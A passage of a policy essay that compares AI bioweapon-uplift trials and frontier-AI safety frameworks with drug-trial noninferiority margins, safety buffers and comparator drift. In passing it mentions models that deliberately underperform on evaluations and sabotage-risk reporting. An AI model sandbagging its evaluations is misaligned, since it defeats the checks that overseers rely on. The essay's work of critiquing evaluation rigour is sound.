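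The laboratory tasks are closer to reality, but Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and let participants do the steps separately. The ratio for a real attack could therefore be higher or lower than the one they measured. An attacker would also face obstacles that an AI model may not help with, which would lower the ratio. But small gains can multiply across steps. If an attack required three independent steps and an AI model raised the chance of completing each by a factor of 1.42, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 2.9. For the three tasks in their main outcome, Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives a combined ratio of only 1.32, perhaps because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the next.

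Small samples are a more ordinary problem, but in this field they may be permanent. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are hard to measure. They would rather observe where participants get stuck and how the AI model helps them continue. Those observations would be useful for designing safeguards, but a company that wants to claim uplift is below a stated limit still needs a confidence interval. A company with only ten participants should say that it can't test the limit, as the EMA asks drug companies to do.

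Trial participants also differ from attackers. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, barred them from asking other people for help and gave them eight weeks. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. These differences could bias the ratio in either direction, because determined people may get more out of a model but may also succeed more often without it.

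How participants use the model matters as much as adherence did in the HIV trials. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and some hardly used the models. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. A person who knew how to use the models might gain more than either trial suggests. But heavier users in the laboratory trial did no better than light ones, so telling participants to use the models more might not have been enough to improve their results.

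The largest difference from drug trials is that the product keeps changing. A pill's ingredients stay the same after its trial, but users can connect an AI model to new software tools, and a stronger model usually follows within months. Drug regulators worry that the control has weakened, whereas the concern here is that the product has become stronger since its trial. In Anthropic's trial of weapon plans, the ratio rose from 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 for Opus 4. Among the PhD-level experts, it rose from 1.32 to 1.82 to 1.97 over three models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer systems built for biology make fewer of the errors that held their participants back.

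What the no-AI group can find online also changes over time. Several developers define uplift relative to a particular year, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic, while Amazon compares its models with whatever is publicly available now. But a control group in 2026 searches the 2026 internet. If that is more useful than the 2023 internet was, the trial understates uplift relative to 2023, and correcting for this still requires something like the constancy assumption.

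Comparing each model with current resources has a worse problem, which resembles biocreep. Suppose those resources include earlier AI models, and each new model gives 1.5 times the success rate of the last. Each would pass a limit of 2, yet after four models the success rate would be 1.5⁴, or about 5 times the original. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and sees comparison with the resources available in a fixed year as a remedy, though it worries that this baseline will become unrealistic as other resources improve. A fixed year is better for judging total risk, for the same reason that regulators want to trace a drug's effect back to placebo, but the current baseline is more relevant for judging what would change if one company withheld one model.

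### Whether to set a number at all

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early argument for numeric limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm itself. A risk threshold might, for example, allow a model to raise the chance of a certain attack by no more than a stated number of percentage points. Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

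Koessler and colleagues expect that once a company has stated how much risk it accepts, it can compare dangers and spend its safety budget where the danger is greatest. They also expect it to be more likely to act on a bad result and less likely to persuade itself afterwards that the risk was acceptable all along. The history of Anthropic's limits gives some support to this last point. When a threshold covers "significant" help, the company that wants to release the model also decides what is significant. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that one of the company's public models could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" if the safeguards failed.

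A company can still change a numerical threshold, as Anthropic did when it moved its threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. But with numbers, outsiders can see the change and work out that a model at 4.3 falls between the two thresholds. It is much harder to say which models fall between "significantly help" and "functionally substitute".

Koessler and colleagues themselves give the main argument against risk thresholds: nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they fail and have decades of accident records, but there are no comparable records of attacks with AI help. The invented example shows how far one poor guess can move a limit. A precise threshold could give false confidence in a calculation that might be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

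But a threshold stated in words depends on the same guesses. Someone who calls a ratio of 2.5 acceptable has made assumptions, perhaps without noticing, about how many people will try, how often they would succeed without AI help, and how bad a success would be. Writing the guesses down lets other people correct them, though it doesn't make them more accurate. This argument supports publishing the calculation more strongly than it supports a strict limit. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model, until risk estimates improve.

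They also warn that a limit on estimated risk rewards low estimates. An uplift trial can produce a low estimate if, for example, the control group already finds the task easy, participants barely use the model, or the model gets too little time and computing power when it works alone. Outside reviewers raised the last problem about a later Anthropic model in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. They agreed with the company that the model probably couldn't replace the expertise needed for novel weapons, but estimated that in one automated test, human participants had received 2 to 10 times the resources that the model had. They also objected that the decision relied on subjective grading by a small number of experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of it. Independent trials would reduce the problem for limits on both risk and capability, since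 a company can underestimate either just as easily.

Another objection is that a limit on one harm ignores most of what matters about AI models, because they have so many uses. The FDA's limits for diabetes drugs had the same fault. The objection is weaker for AI as long as crossing the limit leads to safeguards instead of a ban. Anthropic still sells models that it treats as able to help with known weapons, but it blocks dangerous requests and plans to widen access for trusted researchers. The main drawback of setting the limit too low is then that the filters block legitimate biology.

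Someone must still decide how much risk to accept, weighing lives against benefits and the cost of precautions. Koessler and colleagues think companies should start experimenting with risk thresholds, but they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define them. Most people exposed to an epidemic are not the company's customers, and unlike patients in a drug trial, they are not asked for their consent.

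## Safety margins in rules and company policies for AI models

European regulators let AI companies choose their own limits but ask them to apply a "safety margin". In AI rules, this is usually an uncertainty buffer, the distance a company keeps between its estimate and the limit. The phrase has a different meaning in drug trials. For a diabetes drug, the safety margin was the limit itself, and the caution came from the confidence interval.

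The two tests have the same form (for ratios, the addition takes place on the log scale):

drug trial: estimate + half the width of the confidence interval < margin

AI rule: estimate + uncertainty buffer < limit

A drug trial therefore has a buffer too, but the drug company can't choose its size. The buffer covers only chance error and shrinks as the amount of data grows. An AI company also has to allow for errors that a larger sample wouldn't reduce, such as underestimating a model's capabilities because testers don't know how to draw them out. Those errors are more like a failure of the constancy assumption, and there is no standard formula for them.

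### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign must define measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

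The margin has to account for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. The model may become more capable after the assessment. Testers may have missed some of its abilities, or similar assessments may have proved wrong in the past. Users may find ways around the safeguards or disable them.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but gives no number or method for calculating one. The choice of method can change whether a model passes. Suppose a company sets its limit at a 50% success rate on a dangerous task, and its model succeeds 30% of the time. The measured rate could be 10 points too low by chance, better prompting could add 8 points, and new software tools after release could add 12. Adding all three to the estimate gives 60%, which is over the limit. If the company instead takes the square root of the sum of their squares, as the synthesis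 method does with standard errors, the margin is only 17.5 points. The estimate is then 47.5%, and the model passes.

The plain sum is more accurate here. The square root of the summed squares is correct for independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, but better prompting and new tools nearly always raise a model's success rate. A company could defend either calculation under the Code.

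Safeguards are even harder to allow for, because small losses in their effectiveness matter a lot. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a new trick reduces that to 90, ten times as many requests get through. A buffer of a few percentage points would not cover this drop.

Companies may also express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", and it is unclear how to add a buffer to such an estimate. The most promising item on the Commission's list is the accuracy of past assessments. If outsiders had typically scored 10 points higher with a company's earlier models than its own testers did, that gap would give the company an evidence-based starting point for its buffer, much as old trials gave the FDA a basis for M1.

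Companies must describe their safety margins in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and state what foreseeable conditions would undermine their reasoning. The AI Office can therefore compare different companies' margins, but the public may not be able to, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

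### Models "similarly safe or safer" than another

A company can avoid some of this work by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This amounts to a noninferiority test with the reference model as the comparator. It has three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within "a negligible margin of error".
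3. The company knows of no other difference, for instance in design or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

A model that passes for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the report updates otherwise due every six months.

The second condition is the closest to a margin, but its wording is awkward. Suppose two models each answer about half of a 200-question benchmark correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 10 points to each side. A company that ignored any difference within that interval could pass a model that scored 9 points higher, and a shorter benchmark would widen the interval and make passing easier. E9 warned drug companies against this mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference as proof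 of equivalence.

The word "negligible" should prevent this, because an error of 10 points isn't negligible. But if two models are equally capable, a benchmark would need about 13,100 questions to have a 90% chance of ruling out a 2-point rise. Fewer would do if the models tend to miss the same questions. Running a test of that size costs little, but writing that many good questions about biological weapons is expensive. Under the Code, companies must also allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". With only 200 questions, the new model might have to score 10 points lower than the reference model. Companies are allowed to disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk, so a good deal depends on judgment.

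Assay sensitivity also matters here, because two models that both score 98% on an easy benchmark may differ greatly on hard problems. The Commission partly addresses this by requiring up-to-date benchmarks and precautions against models that deliberately underperform.

Whether the rule prevents biocreep depends on which models can serve as references. One way for a model to qualify is to have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. A model that passed only by comparison has skipped parts of that process, so on a strict reading it can't become the next reference. Under that reading, if each comparison allowed a rise of 2 points, seven models in a row would add at most 2 points in total instead of 14. This is like requiring every new drug to be tested against the original comparator.

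The Commission doesn't state outright that a "similarly safe" model can't be a reference, but the rule for reference models that lose their status supports that reading. A company might argue that it had completed the full process, since the Code allowed it to leave parts out. But if its reference model loses that status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped, which implies that the assessment was incomplete.

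The other route is weaker because any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can be a reference without a full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with extra safeguards in May 2025, is old enough to qualify. Companies also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An old model can therefore serve as the reference for a new one before anyone has had to assess it, like an antibiotic that became a comparator without being shown to work better than a placebo.

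This gap matters less as models improve, because a new model that is no more capable than those of mid-2025 is no longer among the most advanced. On the whole, the reference rule is a reasonable barrier to biocreep. The full assessment is a larger concern, because companies write their own tiers and can revise them. They must record how and why they made each revision, but a series of small, well-explained revisions could still raise the limit.

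### Buffers in company policies

Anthropic once had a numerical buffer. Its 2023 policy called for a sixfold gap in "effective compute" between a model and a dangerous level of ability. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic also retested after every fourfold increase, so a model that just met the buffer would be tested again while still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

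A fixed buffer like this gives less warning when progress is faster. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, a sixfold gap closes in about ten months. If AI itself doubled the rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the gap would close in about five months.

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024. On its policy page, it admits that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold gap, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. This is still a buffer, but outsiders can't check whether a model meets it.

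Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets no numerical buffer or numerical limit on risk. It calls on developers to make "a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. According to the changelog, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing models was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. That is a fair reason to distrust the figure of six, but uncertainty about the right size is also a reason to keep a large buffer. The policy doesn't replace the old buffer with a more cautious rule.

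The remaining numbers define the threshold for AI that automates research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as reached if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. The baseline for this doubling includes the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI.

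The July version makes clear that this baseline does not account for how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace, and that AI tripled it. Progress would be 1.5 times as fast as before, so the threshold would not be met even though AI had tripled the pace. Anthropic chose this baseline because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not simply a large contribution from AI. The choice is defensible, but the company would be comparing itself with a historical control and would have to judge how much of any change was due to AI.

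Anthropic has found a partial substitute for a buffer. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It is sensible to apply some of the stricter requirements when tests can't show which side of a limit a model is on.

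Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in autumn 2025: version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September. Neither company set a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI did quantify severity, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As a buffer, Google DeepMind set an "alert threshold" on its tests, meant to give warning before a model reached a critical level. This works only if, between one round of tests and the next, models improve by less than the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level.

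The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defends capability thresholds as a compromise between limits on risk and limits on computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds don't account for how people will use a model after release, so a buffer would have to cover that uncertainty, among others.

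### When a rival has released a similar model

A company may also relax its requirements because of what other companies do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed this if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

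Anthropic's current policy works the other way round, by committing the company to delay only in certain circumstances. These commitments concern models that cross the threshold for automated research:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has such a model, or soon will, and no rival soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
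| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A rival is close or ahead and can't make that argument | No commitment to delay |

In the last case, Anthropic could use a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead, arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If that argument played a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve it. Anthropic would also have to describe how its safeguards compared with those of its rivals. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the existing risk.

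The case for judging marginal risk is that a company should consider what its decision will change. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. If a similar model is already available, withholding a second one may protect nobody.

But this argument can mislead about the companies' combined effect even when it is true for each of them. Suppose attackers would cause 100 expected deaths a year without AI and 300 with any one of five similar, poorly protected models. If one company withdraws its model, attackers use another, and expected deaths stay at 300. Each company can correctly state that its own model adds no deaths, although together the five add 200 a year. The first company to release its model added all 200. It therefore makes sense to put the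 strictest duty on the leader, as Anthropic does in the first row of the table, though a competitor can release the leader from that duty by catching up.

The calculation also treats the other companies' behaviour as fixed. If one release makes the next easier to justify, or if one company's restraint would make regulation more likely, the marginal effect isn't zero. Whenever Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its policy requires it to describe its efforts to promote regulation, but doesn't require it to estimate how its release would affect its rivals.

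Clauses about rivals create a problem much like that of a weakening comparator in drug trials. A new drug can match an active control that has stopped working without helping patients. Similarly, if the models already on sale become more dangerous, a new model can match them without being safe. Drug regulators can go back to comparing new drugs with the original one, but this remedy is harder to apply to AI because nobody can recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

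OpenAI's clause at least limited the decline, because a company that must stay safer than its rival cannot become the least safe. If the rival stops 90% of dangerous requests and OpenAI stops 99%, OpenAI could drop to 91% but not to 89%. Only a company without such a rule could lower the minimum further. Anthropic has no general minimum of this kind, but it plans to keep its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies do.

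The EU code also has a clause about rivals, which exempts a company from the code's security rules for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Guarding such a model has little point, because thieves can get a better one free. But the downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, so when one company publishes a powerful model, every weaker model becomes exempt. Unlike the reference rule, this exemption does nothing to stop a gradual decline.

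None of these clauses prevents a company from being more cautious. Anthropic's policy leaves the company free to pause in other situations. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### Numbers borrowed from other fields

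Companies that lack the evidence to derive their own limit may want to borrow one from an industry that has more. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute discussed this approach with AI companies and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in 2025. Under the heading "Beware the analogy", the OECD reports that some participants pointed out that advanced AI systems are new, keep changing, have little history of accidents, and have so many uses that it is hard to estimate all the risks. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed limits for it.

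That reply is a good reason to start discussing limits for AI early, but not to copy existing ones, as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours shows. Confirming that limit by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, so engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the plane's parts. For example, if a plane has three independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

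The failure rates of AI safeguards can't be multiplied in the same way. Three filters that each miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests will together miss far more than 1 in a billion if they share a weakness. Attackers will look for such a weakness, a problem that metal fatigue doesn't pose. Participants at the summit also warned that precise probabilities can hide the value judgments behind a limit. That risk is greater when the number is borrowed from another field, where those judgments were about something else.

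AI researchers have also borrowed margins from clinical trials. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) tested Resemble AI's software for detecting AI-generated speech, for instance in fraudulent phone calls. They wanted to show that its accuracy doesn't depend on what people say or who is speaking. They used 10,240 recordings, half real and half AI-generated, and called two groups equivalent if the 99% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of zero.

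They were right to use an equivalence test. They compared their 2-point margin with the margins in three drug trials: 3.5 points for recurrent blood clots or death, 8 points for children with pneumonia who needed more antibiotics, and 12 points for the suppression of HIV. Their margin was narrower than all three, and their confidence level was higher.

The detector was right 98.3% of the time, so its total error rate was 1.7%, less than the margin. Turning the published accuracies into error rates shows how much a 2-point margin can hide:

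| Groups compared | Errors in the first | Errors in the second | Difference in accuracy (99% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake speech, harmless or malicious content | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1 points (−0.4 to 0.6) |
| Real speech, harmless or malicious content | 3.1% | 2.9% | −0.3 points (−1.5 to 1.0) |
| Men or women | 2.1% | 1.3% | −0.8 points (−1.4 to −0.1) |
| Under 40 or older | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.4 points (−0.2 to 1.1) |
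| Eastern or western United States | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.0 points (0.3 to 1.7) |

All five comparisons count as equivalent, but the intervals for gender and region exclude zero, so by the ordinary test the detector's accuracy differs between those groups. It made about 75% more errors with speakers from the western states. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the formula treats every recording as independent even though many came from the same speakers.

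Drug trials can't justify the 2-point margin, because the importance of a percentage point depends on what is being measured. The 8-point margin for repeat courses of antibiotics reflects how often children need them, how harmful another course is and what children gain from a lower dose or a shorter treatment, none of which applies to phone calls. If drug trials could justify a detector's margin, the HIV trial would justify one of 12 points, and a detector could then make errors with 1.7% of one group and almost 13.7% of another.

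Müller and colleagues also argue that 2 points is a demanding margin because random splits of smaller samples, with 1,280 recordings in each half, sometimes failed to meet it. But this shows only that those samples were too small to test the margin reliably, not that a 2-point difference is harmless. Similarly, the cost of a large drug trial doesn't make a wide margin acceptable.

Justifying a margin would have to start with how errors affect callers. Most of the detector's errors were false alarms about real speech, and most phone calls are real. If the detector missed fakes equally often in both regions, the 1-point regional gap in the table comes entirely from real speech, where the gap is 2 points. False alarms would then affect about 4.2% of western speakers and 2.2% of eastern ones, a difference of 20,000 false alarms per million real calls. The confidence interval for that gap would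 run from about 0.7 to 3.3 points, so the detector would fail even the 2-point margin.
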